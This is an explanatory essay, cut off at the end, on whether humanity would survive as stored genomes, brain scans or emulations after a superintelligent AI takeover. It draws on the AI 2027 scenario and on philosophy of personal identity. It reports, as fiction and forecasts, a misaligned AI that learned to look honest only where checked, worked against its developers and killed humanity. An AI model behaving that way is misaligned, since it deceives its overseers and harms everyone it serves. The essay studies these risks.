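# Human survival as stored records under superintelligent AI

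## What it would mean to survive only as records

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence often ask whether humans would live or die if AI systems came to hold all real power over the future. They also describe futures in between, in which humans control nothing and may all be dead, but the AIs keep human genomes, writings, recordings or brain scans in storage. People disagree about whether humanity would have survived in such a world, what the stored material would be worth, and whether anyone could agree in advance to become part of it.

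### The memory bank in *AI 2027*

The closing paragraphs of *AI 2027* describe one such future. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and two other colleagues, and they published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company that builds AIs better than humans at every mental task, then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company continues despite evidence that its AI is working against it. By mid-2030 a single AI, called Consensus-1, has no rival left and has killed the human population.

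Five years later, the AI's robots are spreading through the solar system, and datacentres, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth's surface. A memory bank somewhere holds the genomes of all animals and plants, including humans, and brain scans "when appropriate". The robots scanned the brains of the human dead "for future study or revival", but the scenario ends without anyone being revived.

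Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues attach a short footnote to the sentence about the scans: "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably." They give no further reason for the AI's choice, and they don't settle whether a scan preserves a person. If a good enough scan does, almost everybody alive in 2030 survived, and the dead are presumably the few whose brains the robots could not scan. If not, everybody died, and the AI has only detailed records of them.

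Another remaining trace of humanity is a group of human-like creatures the AI has bred, which are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They sit in something like an office all day, watching readouts and excitedly approving of everything. Their approval changes nothing, but they satisfy a drive left over from the AI's training. They may well have experiences, but none of them is a person who lived before the takeover.

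All of this is a scenario, which *AI 2027* presents as "one of many possible futures". It draws on trends in computing, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and it warns that its forecasts are less well supported after 2026. Some of its predictions can now be checked. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the quantities they had forecast for 2025 had moved at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, using an estimate by the evaluation group METR, that AI was already speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario had predicted for five months later. They now expect AI systems that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately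 slows the work down.

These checks bear on how fast AI is advancing but give no evidence about what a superintelligence would put in a memory bank. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues were unsure about that from the start. In their main story the AI has almost no concern for what humans want, yet they write in a footnote that it is "quite plausible" that such an AI would care about human well-being to some extent.

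### Superintelligence, optimisation and takeover

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human or human institution at nearly every task. *AI 2027* defines it slightly more strictly, as an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

Optimisation means choosing, from many possible actions, those that score highest by some goal. A route planner that optimises only for travel time will send lorries past a primary school if that is the fastest route, because its goal leaves out noise and danger. Similarly, an AI that optimises for knowledge might collect every brain scan it could get for the information it contains, but never turn one back into a living mind, because doing so would add little to the score.

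A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers intended. Training mostly rewarded the misaligned AI in *AI 2027* for succeeding at difficult tasks. A small part of the training rewarded honesty, but the company could only reward honesty it could verify, so the AI learned to look honest where someone might check. It ended up with a mix of drives to do research, gain knowledge and resources, and preserve and strengthen the collective of its own copies. Keeping stored records of human brains would fit those drives quite well.

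AI takeover happens when misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over the future. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, does not count it as a takeover if AIs acquire their power by paying humans for it and largely keep their side of the bargain, or if digital successors of humanity, such as emulated human minds, hold an appreciable share of the power.

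Authority is the power to make decisions that others, including AIs, must respect, and to change those decisions later. A person can be healthy, rich and content without it.

### From an archive to self-government

"Survival" can refer to at least seven different outcomes after superintelligence. The table orders them by how much of human life they retain, from least to most, and shows whether anyone is having experiences in each one and who decides what happens next.

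| Outcome | Is anyone having experiences? | Who decides what happens next? |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural archive | No | The AI that keeps it |
| Genome archive | No | The AI that keeps it |
| Brain scan | No | The AI that keeps it |
| Paused emulation | No, for as long as the pause lasts | Whoever can restart it |
| Running emulation under another's control | Yes, if emulations can be conscious | Whoever controls the computer |
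| Living humans without authority | Yes | The AI |
| Living humans with authority | Yes | Humans, though perhaps only a few |

In the table, human experience returns in the middle rows, once an emulation starts to run, but humans make decisions only in the last row. So a future can contain an enormous amount of human experience while the AI still makes every decision. A single future can also combine several of these outcomes, as the memory bank in *AI 2027* does with its genomes and scans. The rows are not ordered by how pleasant each outcome would be. A running emulation in torment is further down the table than an archive, but few people would prefer it.

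Joan Pritchard, an invented person, illustrates the differences. She drives a bus in Hull and sings alto in a choir. She has not spoken to her brother Alan since they fell out over their mother's house, though she half intends to ring him at Christmas.

In a cultural archive, all that remains of Joan is her voice in a recording of the choir, some photographs and about forty angry emails. These are records, meaning any stored information about humans that does not itself think or act, from books to genomes to brain scans. A patient reader could learn a good deal about Joan from them, perhaps even that she would have phoned Alan in the end. But nobody is left who feels anything about the quarrel, and the AI decides whether any reader ever opens the file.

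If the records also included her genome, the AI could grow a baby with Joan's DNA. The child would be something like an identical twin born centuries later. She might have Joan's eyes and possibly her ear for harmony, but she would have none of Joan's memories and would not know who Alan was. A genome archive could restart the human species without bringing back anyone who had lived before, and the new humans would know only as much of human culture as the AI chose to teach them.

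A brain scan is a much more personal record, a stored description of one person's brain that is meant to be detailed enough to rebuild that person's mind. If Joan's scan is that detailed, it includes the quarrel and the plan to ring at Christmas. Whether a mind rebuilt from it would be Joan, or a new person who remembers being Joan, depends on one's theory of personal identity. Either way, the scan itself does not think or feel, and the AI can keep, study or wipe it without asking anyone.

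An emulation, also called an upload, is a computer model of a particular brain that behaves as that brain would. Suppose an engineer has built one from Joan's scan, run it for an afternoon and stopped it just as Joan was asking where Alan was. It is now a paused emulation, which is stored without running and has no experiences. It is as much a record as the scan is. But someone who has only the scan must still build a working model from it, and may fail, whereas someone who has the paused emulation can restart it with one command. Joan would then finish her question with no sense that time had passed, whether the pause had lasted a minute or a thousand years. That would be a revival, which means returning a stored person to conscious life, either in a body or as a running emulation.

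Once the emulation runs, and if emulations can be conscious at all, Joan can be lonely or amused again. She can ask for Alan and refuse to cooperate until she gets an answer. But whoever controls the computer can make a hundred copies of her, slow her down, or restart her from a point before she refused, so her objections have force only if the controller decides to respect them.

Redwood Research counts an upload as a death only if the person did not consent to it and would not be fine with it on reflection, including when they object because of what happens to them afterwards. By this definition, Joan might count as a death even though her upload is running and talking, while a neighbour in identical circumstances who had asked to be uploaded would not. The definition also counts people as dead if an AI rewires their brains to make them approve of it. The test is therefore whether the person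 would endorse the outcome, not whether someone with their memories is awake.

An emulation need not be at anyone's mercy, though. Joan's trouble in the fifth row comes more from being controlled than from running on a computer. In principle, emulated people could own the machines they run on, vote and hold office. In the gentler "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues leave it to society to decide what rights digital minds should have and whether people may upload themselves and make as many copies as they like.

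Living humans can be in much the same position. The race ending of *AI 2027* describes a period in 2029, before its catastrophe, when most diseases have cures, poverty has ended and everyone can draw a luxurious basic income. Leaders and managers carry on as a charade, because the AIs already make the decisions that matter. In that world, Joan might still drive her bus because she likes it, and she could ring Alan this evening. She could vote for a council, but the council would approve whatever timetable the AIs had drawn up. By any ordinary standard she has survived, and rather well, but the arrangement lasts only as long as the AI has room for it, which in the scenario is less than a year.

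In a bleaker version, Redwood Research points out, an AI with only a very slight preference for keeping humans alive might destroy the biosphere and house the survivors in a shelter. Others think that life could be good even if humans don't have the final say. Richard Ngo, whose talk appears in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, expects future beings to differ greatly in power and intelligence, and argues for aiming at "healthy asymmetric" relations between them, like those between parent and child. The comparison is hopeful but slightly uncomfortable, since parents ordinarily raise children to make their own decisions and an AI may have no such plan for humans.

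In the last row, Joan and her neighbours can remove the council, have the AIs redraw the timetable, and change it back if they hate the new one. Being able to change it back is part of the definition of authority. A population that voted irrevocably to let an AI run everything would have exercised authority in that vote but would have none afterwards.

"Humans with authority" may also mean very few humans. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, any change to the rules that govern the AIs needs approval from a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Joan is not on it. She could live out her life under that committee without noticing much difference from rule by a kindly AI. *AI 2027* acknowledges the parallel in a footnote, using C. S. Lewis's term "Conditioners" for those who gain the power to shape all later generations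 as they please. It applies the term to both the AIs in the race ending and the committee in the slowdown ending.

The hardest disagreements concern the rows in which Joan exists only as a record. Some people hold that she is simply dead there, along with everyone else, and that calling the files "survival" disguises an extinction. Others believe that the pattern in her brain made her Joan, so a detailed enough scan gives her a real chance of living again. A third group thinks the records are worth keeping even if nobody ever wakes, because they preserve something of human lives and knowledge. Still others fear that a stored mind is at the mercy of whoever holds it for as long as the storage lasts, and that Joan might be better off erased.

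## The case that survival as records is not survival

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are the best-known writers who refuse to call this outcome survival. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill all humans. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the book's online supplement, considers whether a superintelligence might instead keep humans as relics of its past.

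They think this very unlikely. They add that even an AI that cared about its history would not have to keep anyone alive and well. It might preserve human brains "in amber", or keep a digital file of how the atoms in people's bodies were arranged. They mostly expect a superintelligence to just kill everyone, but can't rule out that it would keep records or occasionally run emulations in a controlled setting.

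Yudkowsky and Soares describe the most plausible story they know of in which humans go on living. The AI keeps records of the dead and sends out probes to harvest the stars. The probes eventually meet an alien civilisation, which buys a copy of the record of Earth and runs digital humans for its own purposes. The humans in this "alien zoo" can then debate whether it was technically true that everyone died. Yudkowsky and Soares do not consider this a happy possibility.

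They state that verdict more than they argue for it. At least three arguments could support it: a record has no experiences, a record cannot choose or object, and nearly all of humanity's possible future is gone even if somebody later runs a few of the recorded people. These arguments don't always apply together. The zoo's inhabitants think, feel and quarrel with one another, so if the zoo is still a loss, it must be for some reason other than a lack of experience.

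### A record has no experiences

While Joan Pritchard is a file, nothing can go well or badly for her. She doesn't hear the choir or miss her brother. The philosopher Hilary Greaves uses a similar idea to define extinction in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). She suggests that humans are special partly because they have an unusually high capacity for well-being, so the kind of extinction worth worrying about is the premature end of Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and sentient (able to feel). If the AI in charge feels nothing, a solar system full of datacentres, scans and paused emulations would count as extinction in this sense, however much information it held.

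But a patient under a general anaesthetic may have no experiences for several hours, and nobody thinks she has died. She differs from Joan's scan mainly in that the anaesthetist intends to wake her and nearly always can. So losing experience amounts to death only if nobody is going to restore it. The argument is very strong against a memory bank that no one will ever run, but weaker against one whose owner plans to revive people, provided that the person who wakes is the person who went into storage.

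### A record cannot choose or object

Joan's scan contains a half-formed plan to ring her brother at Christmas, and that plan will stay the same for as long as the scan is stored. She can't decide against the call, realize she was wrong about their mother's house, or object to being stored. A file lacks meaningful human agency as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki, 2026) describes it: the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI.

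Babies and people in comas cannot challenge decisions either, but they are alive, and parents, doctors and courts act for them. Joan's inability to object becomes dangerous when nobody with power will speak for her, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where the AI is accountable to no one. The argument therefore shows that stored people are defenceless, but it doesn't by itself show that they are dead.

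This also applies to running emulations and living humans whenever the AI ignores their objections. Still, an ignored objection is better than none, because someone may eventually listen. A superintelligence might be able to predict from Joan's scan what she would say, but it would decide whether to make that prediction, whereas a living Joan can raise the matter herself.

### Nearly all of humanity's possible future is gone

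This argument came up in May 2024 in the comments on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, which set out the institute's plan to tell the public bluntly that misaligned AI would kill everyone. A critic replied that humans might well survive a takeover. Keeping them would take a small share of the AI's resources, the critic argued, so they might get "a solar system or two" and basically decent lives, although many people could die in the takeover itself.

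One commenter called even this "an utter loss scenario". The next commenter felt that the thought of all the stars exploding was very different from the thought of the Earth exploding, and was not confident enough about morality to dismiss the difference. The answer was that there is some difference, but losing a factor of 10²³ of the resources that could host life and goodness is extremely close to losing everything.

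The exact figure depends on what humans keep, but their share is practically nothing in every case. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a 2025 forum post, estimates that a civilisation from Earth could reach about 4 billion galaxies. With a hundred billion stars in each, that makes 4 × 10²⁰ stars, so people who kept just one would have lost a factor nearer 10²⁰ or 10²¹ than 10²³. If they kept only the Earth and the sunlight that falls on it, the factor would be far larger than 10²³.

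It is harder to say who suffers the loss. In the discussion of *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, one commenter says the universe is so rich that their selfish desires would be satisfied almost immediately, leaving the rest for the welfare of other minds. If most people are like that, the eight billion now alive would hardly notice the missing galaxies. The loss falls on the beings who would have lived there, who will now never exist.

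Philosophers disagree about whether that is a loss at all. Greaves explains that it is an enormous loss on a totalist view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. The answer is much less clear on a person-affecting view, which roughly holds that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. The 10²³ figure is a measure of resources, and it measures moral loss only for someone who believes that the world gets better in proportion to the number of good lives in it.

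The commenters were also arguing about living humans rather than scans. If humanity's share of the universe were all that mattered, people left with a pleasant solar system would have lost almost exactly as much as people stored in a memory bank. Some writers on the long-term future group such outcomes together. William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, describes a prevailing approach that aims to avoid "roughly zero-value" futures, and gives human extinction and misaligned AI takeover as the examples. Another participant in the MIRI discussion agreed that the two scenarios might look similar from that perspective, but thought the average person would find brain states on a hard drive much more alarming than life on Earth under AI surveillance, and "not necessarily for bad reasons".

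The argument from lost resources can even favour records. A comment on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* imagines a stingy superintelligence that doesn't scan anyone. It lets humanity die and restarts it when convenient from genetic data and internet archives, using AIs that pretend to be human to raise the first generation. According to the comment, this would kill everyone now living but preserve the future of humanity. If the AI then gave the new humans a few billion galaxies, the 10²³ argument would no longer be an objection, even though Joan and everyone else alive today would be dead.

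### Is it an existential catastrophe?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and explains in *The Precipice* that extinction is only the most obvious way for that to happen.

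Humans are biologically extinct in a future that contains only records. Sienicki and Sienicki define extinction as having no living members of *Homo sapiens* left, and genome files and brain scans are not alive. Bostrom's definition is harder to apply, because a superintelligence built on Earth could itself count as intelligent life that began there. Ord's definition raises the same difficulty. *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes him as saying that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to.

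Under both definitions, then, much depends on what the AI does next. In an extreme case given by Greaves, an AI that felt nothing could wipe out humanity without causing an existential catastrophe, provided that it went on to create large numbers of other beings with very good lives. It would still have killed eight billion people, and her point is only that, from an impartial point of view, the value of the long future might survive. In *AI 2027*, the AI fills that future with research, robots and creatures in an office who approve of what it does. Few people would say that this fulfils humanity's potential.

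The records matter mainly to whether the loss is permanent. If the scans are good enough, somebody could still restart humanity, so perhaps its potential survives in the records. Greaves considers a definition of "potential" that would have this result: the value of the best future that is still possible. She rejects it because almost nothing would then count as a catastrophe, since in principle a freak quantum fluctuation could restore an extinct humanity down to the last atom.

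She also describes a world dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humans die out, but has about a 1 per cent chance of falling first. Despite this "narrow escape hatch", the dictatorship's arrival is surely still an existential catastrophe, because it makes very good futures much less likely. Greaves therefore prefers to measure the loss in expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability.

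The same calculation applies to a memory bank. Suppose that humanity's future had an expected value of V before the takeover, and that afterwards there is a probability p that the AI will one day restore humans to a future just as good. If the records are otherwise worth nothing, the expected value has fallen from V to pV. If p is 1 per cent, the takeover has destroyed 99 per cent of the expected value and the records have preserved the rest. The takeover would still be an existential catastrophe unless the records made a good revival fairly likely.

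In the 2024 discussion, a member of MIRI guessed that there was perhaps an even chance that the AI would not store any human brain states in the long term. If it did store them for trade, the commenter put the chance that aliens would buy them and that a flourishing human civilisation would result at below 1 per cent. On these figures, the chance of a good future by that route is less than half a per cent. The figures are one person's rough guesses and leave out the possibility that the AI revives people itself. If a revival did go well, Greaves's approach would count it as a second event, an "existential eucatastrophe", which raises expected value about as much as the takeover lowered it.

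### Why extinction would be bad

In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Émile Torres (2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humans die out, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. Theories of why extinction is bad disagree about which of the two matters, so the value of a memory bank depends on the theory.

On what Torres calls equivalence views, all the badness of extinction lies in Going Extinct, the process by which humanity dies out. An AI that killed eight billion people would have committed the worst massacre possible, but the absence of people afterwards would not be a further loss. On these views, a scan matters only if it saves the person scanned. If people live on through their scans, an AI that painlessly scanned everyone did far less harm than one that simply killed them. Otherwise, the scans make no difference. A genome archive makes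 no difference either way, since it saves nobody who was alive.

Further-loss views hold that Being Extinct is also bad, because there will be no future generations and nobody to continue human science and music. In the most famous version, Derek Parfit thought that the difference between peace and the death of 99 per cent of humanity was much smaller than the difference between the death of 99 per cent and 100 per cent, because only the last step ends human history. With a memory bank, human history could start again from the stored genomes after everyone had died, so a further-loss theorist has a reason to want the genomes kept even if no individual ever returns.

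Some theorists also think humanity's existence has "final" value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not just for the welfare of the people in it. James Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* examines this idea. Records would preserve this value only if humanity can exist without any living humans, which seems implausible.

Pro-extinctionists believe that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, usually because of the suffering in human lives or the harm that humans do to other species. Most of them condemn involuntary killing as a means to extinction, so they would condemn an AI takeover. After a takeover, though, they would presumably want the AI to leave the genomes in the freezer or, better still, destroy them.

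Torres also warns that "human extinction" has several meanings, so two people might agree that it must never happen without agreeing on what it is. Someone who counts artificial descendants as human could see a takeover by a sufficiently admirable AI as a succession, however terrible the deaths, while someone who uses "human" only for *Homo sapiens* would see it as the end of humanity.

### Does authority matter if life is good?

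An AI could avoid most of these losses by keeping people alive and happy while it made all the decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki still list permanent disempowerment as an existential endpoint, beside extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation. They mean that humanity has permanently lost both its influence over where civilisation is going and any realistic way of getting it back. This could happen even if the population were large, healthy and prosperous. Letting machines make decisions does not count by itself, since people constantly delegate decisions and keep the power to take them back.

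Disempowerment doesn't require a hostile AI either. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary incentives could gradually erode human influence over the main systems of society, without any single breakthrough in AI. For example, a bus company that no longer needs drivers would have less reason to listen to Joan, and so would a state that no longer needs her taxes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two of these gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues.

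The practical case for human authority is that good treatment might not last. One commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* calls the position of comfortable, powerless humans a "very fragile equilibrium" and argues that they would go extinct, quickly or slowly, if they became slightly less valuable to the AI than other uses of the same resources. Another commenter accepts that AIs might devote some resources to preserving humanity but objects that "we don't get to choose what existence means". It could mean storage space for a brain scan, and people without authority could not stop the AI from moving them out of their houses and into a memory bank.

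On this account, authority is insurance, and someone who trusted the AI completely could do without it. Others think running one's own affairs is part of a good life. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) starts from a modern version of Aristotle's ethics, in which highly intelligent agents flourish only if they can pursue complex projects. This requires some willingness to choose those projects themselves and resist arbitrary interference. The paper is about AIs, and concludes that a powerful AI with these virtues would endanger humanity even if it didn't set out to make human lives worse. But if the premise is true of intelligent agents in general, it is also true of humans, and a contented population with no say in its own affairs is missing part of a good life.

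Bostrom made a similar judgement in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He lists a lifetime prison sentence as well as death among outcomes that are "terminal" for a single person, and mentions permanent enslavement as well as genocide for a whole people. A lifetime in a comfortable prison would presumably still count as terminal.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* takes a more relaxed view. It argues that a superintelligence could run the world while leaving people's decisions their own, just as physics governs everything people do without coercing them. But people would permanently lose room to grow. Their share of the universe would be so small that no human could ever become as capable as the ruling AIs, and in the very distant future human civilisation would have to shrink or end sooner.

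Joan has never had much authority. She has one vote in Hull, which might count for nothing even if humans stayed in control. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that an AI that faithfully served a few people could let them take control of everyone else. Joan might sensibly prefer a kind AI to rule by a few cruel people, but she would be giving up her small place in a society that can notice and reverse its mistakes. How much that matters to her will depend on how many mistakes she expects the AI to make.

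Even if authority matters a great deal, humans who live comfortably without it have lost much less than humans stored as records. Sienicki and Sienicki describe humanity's condition in terms of biological survival, the capacity to sustain a civilisation, and agency. The comfortable humans have kept the first and perhaps some of the second. The stored humans have none of the three, only whatever chance of recovery their records provide. Living people can also have children, make friends, call their relatives and ask the AI for better terms. A theory that rates the two groups almost equally because neither owns many galaxies is a poor guide to who has survived, though it may be a reasonable guide to the use of galaxies.

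MIRI's staff seem to make much the same distinction. The commenter who gave the odds on storage and trade also wrote that people at the institute probably wouldn't be comfortable saying AI was going to kill everyone if they thought it was likely to leave a few humans biologically alive. The possibility that someone could rebuild people from stored information did not make them as uncomfortable with that claim.

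## The case that a detailed enough record can bring a person back

If someone could rebuild Joan Pritchard from stored information, perhaps she never really died. On this view, a good enough scan of her brain leaves her like a patient in a coma. No one can reach her now, but someone with the right technology could wake her.

People can survive a pause in their brain's electrical activity. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) cites operations in which surgeons cool a patient until the heart stops and the brain falls electrically silent. Patients routinely recover full neurological function after 30 minutes in this state. Since the electrical activity had stopped, their memories must have persisted in the structure of the brain. If that structure is what made Joan who she was, a complete description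 of it might preserve her through a much longer gap.

But the surgical patient wakes with her own brain, while Joan's scan only describes hers. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) examines whether a person could survive being uploaded. He asks separately whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original.

### Would an emulation be conscious?

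Biological theorists of consciousness hold that only living things can be conscious. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He points out that although nobody knows how a silicon chip could have experiences, nobody knows how a mass of neurons could either.

For his main argument, he imagines surgeons replacing Joan's neurons, one at a time, with electronic parts. Each part sends the same signals the old neuron would have sent, so Joan's behaviour doesn't change, and she still says she is conscious if anyone asks. Eventually she has no neurons left and her brain is a computer. Along the way, her experiences must have vanished suddenly, faded out or continued as before.

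If a person's conscious experiences vanished suddenly as their neurons were replaced, one particular replacement must have caused the loss. Chalmers divides that replacement into ten smaller ones, finds the crucial one, and divides it again, until he reaches a single neuron or part of one. Replacing it would turn a full mental life into none at all, which seems extremely unlikely.

If Joan's experience faded gradually instead, then halfway through she might see only in black and white. She would still admire the conductor's red scarf and insist that nothing had changed, because her new parts send the same signals to her mouth. She would be functioning normally while being drastically wrong about her own experience. Chalmers finds this hard to believe too, and concludes that her experiences most probably continue throughout. If so, the finished computer is conscious because of its organisation,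 and a computer with the same organisation would be conscious even if somebody had built it all at once from a scan.

Joan's own testimony can't support the argument, because her electronic parts would make her say she was conscious whether or not she was. Chalmers also assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does. He accepts that if it can't, a perfect emulation of this kind is impossible.

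The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci replied to Chalmers in the same book, in *Mind uploading* (2014). He thinks conscious uploads are unlikely, because mind and body are inseparable and a simulation need not have all the properties of what it simulates. Chalmers agrees that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. But a simulated computer really is a computer, and he thinks consciousness is more like computing than like wetness. Pigliucci complains that defenders of uploading are trying to settle an empirical question by philosophical argument. John Danaher, who summarised the exchange for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, found merit in some of Pigliucci's objections but thought others failed to engage with Chalmers's arguments.

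Pigliucci is right that nobody has tested any of this, but anyone who believes neurons are essential still has to explain what happens to Joan as her neurons disappear. Wang, in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, ties consciousness to energy-dissipating processes that belong to one particular physical system and cannot be copied into another. On this view, an upload would either have no consciousness or have its own, separate from that of the person scanned.

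### Would it be the same person?

Even a conscious emulation might not be Joan. A molecule-for-molecule twin of Joan would have the same sort of experiences, but shooting Joan would still kill Joan. Chalmers gives one argument that destructive uploading, in which the scan destroys the brain, is a form of death, and another that it is a form of survival.

The pessimistic argument starts with a scan that does no harm. Dave goes in for a scan on Monday, and on Tuesday there are two conscious beings, BioDave at home and DigiDave in a computer. It is natural to think that BioDave still owns Dave's house and that DigiDave is some sort of copy. Chalmers sets out the reasoning in three lines:

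1. When the scan leaves the brain intact, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the brain survives, then DigiDave is not Dave when the scan destroys the brain.
3. So when the scan destroys the brain, DigiDave is not Dave.

An optimist has to reject a premise, and "closest-continuer" theorists reject the premise that destructive and non-destructive scans must have the same result. They believe that a person survives as whichever later being continues them most closely, so Dave survives as BioDave if BioDave still exists, and otherwise as DigiDave. On this view, an ugly consequence is that the robots in *AI 2027* turned the scans into survivors by killing the originals. If the robots had left those people alive, the scans would have been mere copies. Chalmers notes that some people will find it unacceptable for survival to depend on outside facts of this sort.

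Alternatively, DigiDave, the digital copy, might be Dave even while BioDave, the biological original, is alive. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave. If both are Dave, they must be identical to each other, yet they soon differ, for example when BioDave has a cold, which DigiDave can't catch.

In his optimistic argument, Chalmers imagines replacing 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with electronic parts that do the same job. He calls the person who exists after *n* months Dave*ₙ*, so Dave₀ is the original and Dave₁₀₀ has no neurons left.

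1. For every *n* below 100, Dave*ₙ₊₁* is the same person as Dave*ₙ*.
2. If that is true, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.
3. So Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

A critic could say that identity comes in degrees, as baldness does, and that Dave dies a little each month. Chalmers answers that everyone might then be dying gradually in ordinary life, because brains replace their matter over the years.

Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave survives a replacement that takes 100 months, he should survive one that takes an afternoon, especially if he stays awake and his stream of consciousness is unbroken. A few minutes or seconds seems no different in principle. At the limit, the surgeons replace the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading. Chalmers thinks a pessimist's best reply is that the person survives gradual replacement because of the intermediate stages. Similarly, a ship remains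 the same ship if its owners replace one plank at a time, but an exact duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship.

Chalmers leans towards optimism, but he says he would hesitate before a destructive upload and is reasonably confident only about the gradual kind. The robots in *AI 2027* scan the brains of people they have already killed, so Joan never passes through a half-electronic stage, and her stream of consciousness has stopped. That interruption need not matter in itself, since the surgical patient's stream stopped too, but the patient kept the same brain throughout, while Joan has only the scan.

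### Survival without identity

Chalmers thinks an optimist's best answer to the puzzle of the two Daves comes from Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a surgeon who puts each half of a person's brain into a different body, where both halves keep working and retain much of the person's character and memory. The original person can't be identical to both people who wake up, because they are two different people. Yet this hardly seems as bad as dying, since the original would have survived if only one half had kept working.

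Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is a relation he called R, not identity. R is roughly the continuity of memories, intentions and character, and a person can have it to more than one successor. Suppose an AI started ten emulations from Joan's scan. None would be the same person as her, but all ten would remember the quarrel over the house and half-intend to ring Alan at Christmas. On Parfit's view, each would give Joan what matters in survival. It is less clear which of them would own her flat, or which Alan should think of as his sister. Chalmers admits that the view raises "uncomfortable questions" about whether the copies have the same rights as the original.

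Pigliucci draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of case. He thinks that if the original can walk away from the scanner, uploading only duplicates people and doesn't preserve them.

In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that people could upload themselves only if a mind were an abstract object, like a novel, which exists wherever there is a copy. The leading theories of personal identity treat a mind as one particular thing, like a single copy of the novel, which can't be transmitted. He concludes that Chalmers's argument is unsound. A follower of Parfit might accept all of this and still think that ten people who each carry on Joan's life are a good outcome for her, even if none of them is strictly the same thing as Joan. Whether that would console her probably depends on how much she cares about being there herself.

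### What philosophers answer

Two large surveys show how professional philosophers divide over personal survival. In 2009, the PhilPapers survey asked 931 of them about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a larger survey from 2020, which 1,785 philosophers completed. About 1,000 of them answered a question on mind uploading, which the survey described as replacing a brain with a digital emulation.

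| Question | Survival | Death | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, 2009 | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| Teletransporter, 2020 | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Mind uploading, 2020 | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

Philosophers seem to have turned against the view that a person survives teletransportation, but Bourget and Chalmers warn against comparing the survey results across years. The 2020 figures cover a much broader group of philosophers and leave out people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue.

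Comparing the two answers from 2020 is safer. "Death" led by 5 percentage points for the teletransporter and by 27 for uploading. The extra doubt about uploading probably concerns consciousness, since a teletransported person would at least have a normal brain. Only 33 per cent of respondents to a question on consciousness favoured functionalism, and 39 per cent of respondents to another question thought that some future AI systems would be conscious.

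Philosophers' answers to the teletransporter question also depend heavily on their theory of identity. Chalmers reports that in 2009, among those who thought that a person consists in psychological continuity, 67 per cent chose survival and 22 per cent chose death. Among those who thought that a person is a biological organism, 12 per cent chose survival and 70 per cent chose death.

Bourget and Chalmers don't claim that a majority of philosophers is likely to be right. The uploading question also didn't specify whether the replacement happens gradually or all at once, which Chalmers considers the most important detail. Even so, anyone who calls Joan's scan a form of survival should know that specialists reject the idea by about two to one.

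### Rebuilding a person from letters and recordings

Most people who have ever lived left no brain scan, but Chalmers also discusses "reconstructive uploading", in which a superintelligence rebuilds someone from medical data, genes, recordings, writings and other people's memories of them. Human brains share a general structure, so limited information might allow a fuller reconstruction than one would expect. If an AI rebuilt Einstein accurately enough, an optimist would say that he had woken from a long coma, while a pessimist would say that the AI had made a good copy of him.

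Ordinary records probably couldn't make such a reconstruction accurate enough. Joan's forty emails show that she was furious about the house, but not whether she would have phoned at Christmas or what she used to think about while driving through Hull at six in the morning. Many different minds could have written those emails, so the AI would have to choose one and invent the missing details. The result might convince anyone who met her. After a takeover, there might be nobody left who could spot the mistakes, because Alan would be a reconstruction too.

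Chalmers writes about uploading in the hope that some future being will reconstruct him, "if only to prove me wrong".

### What a preserved brain retains

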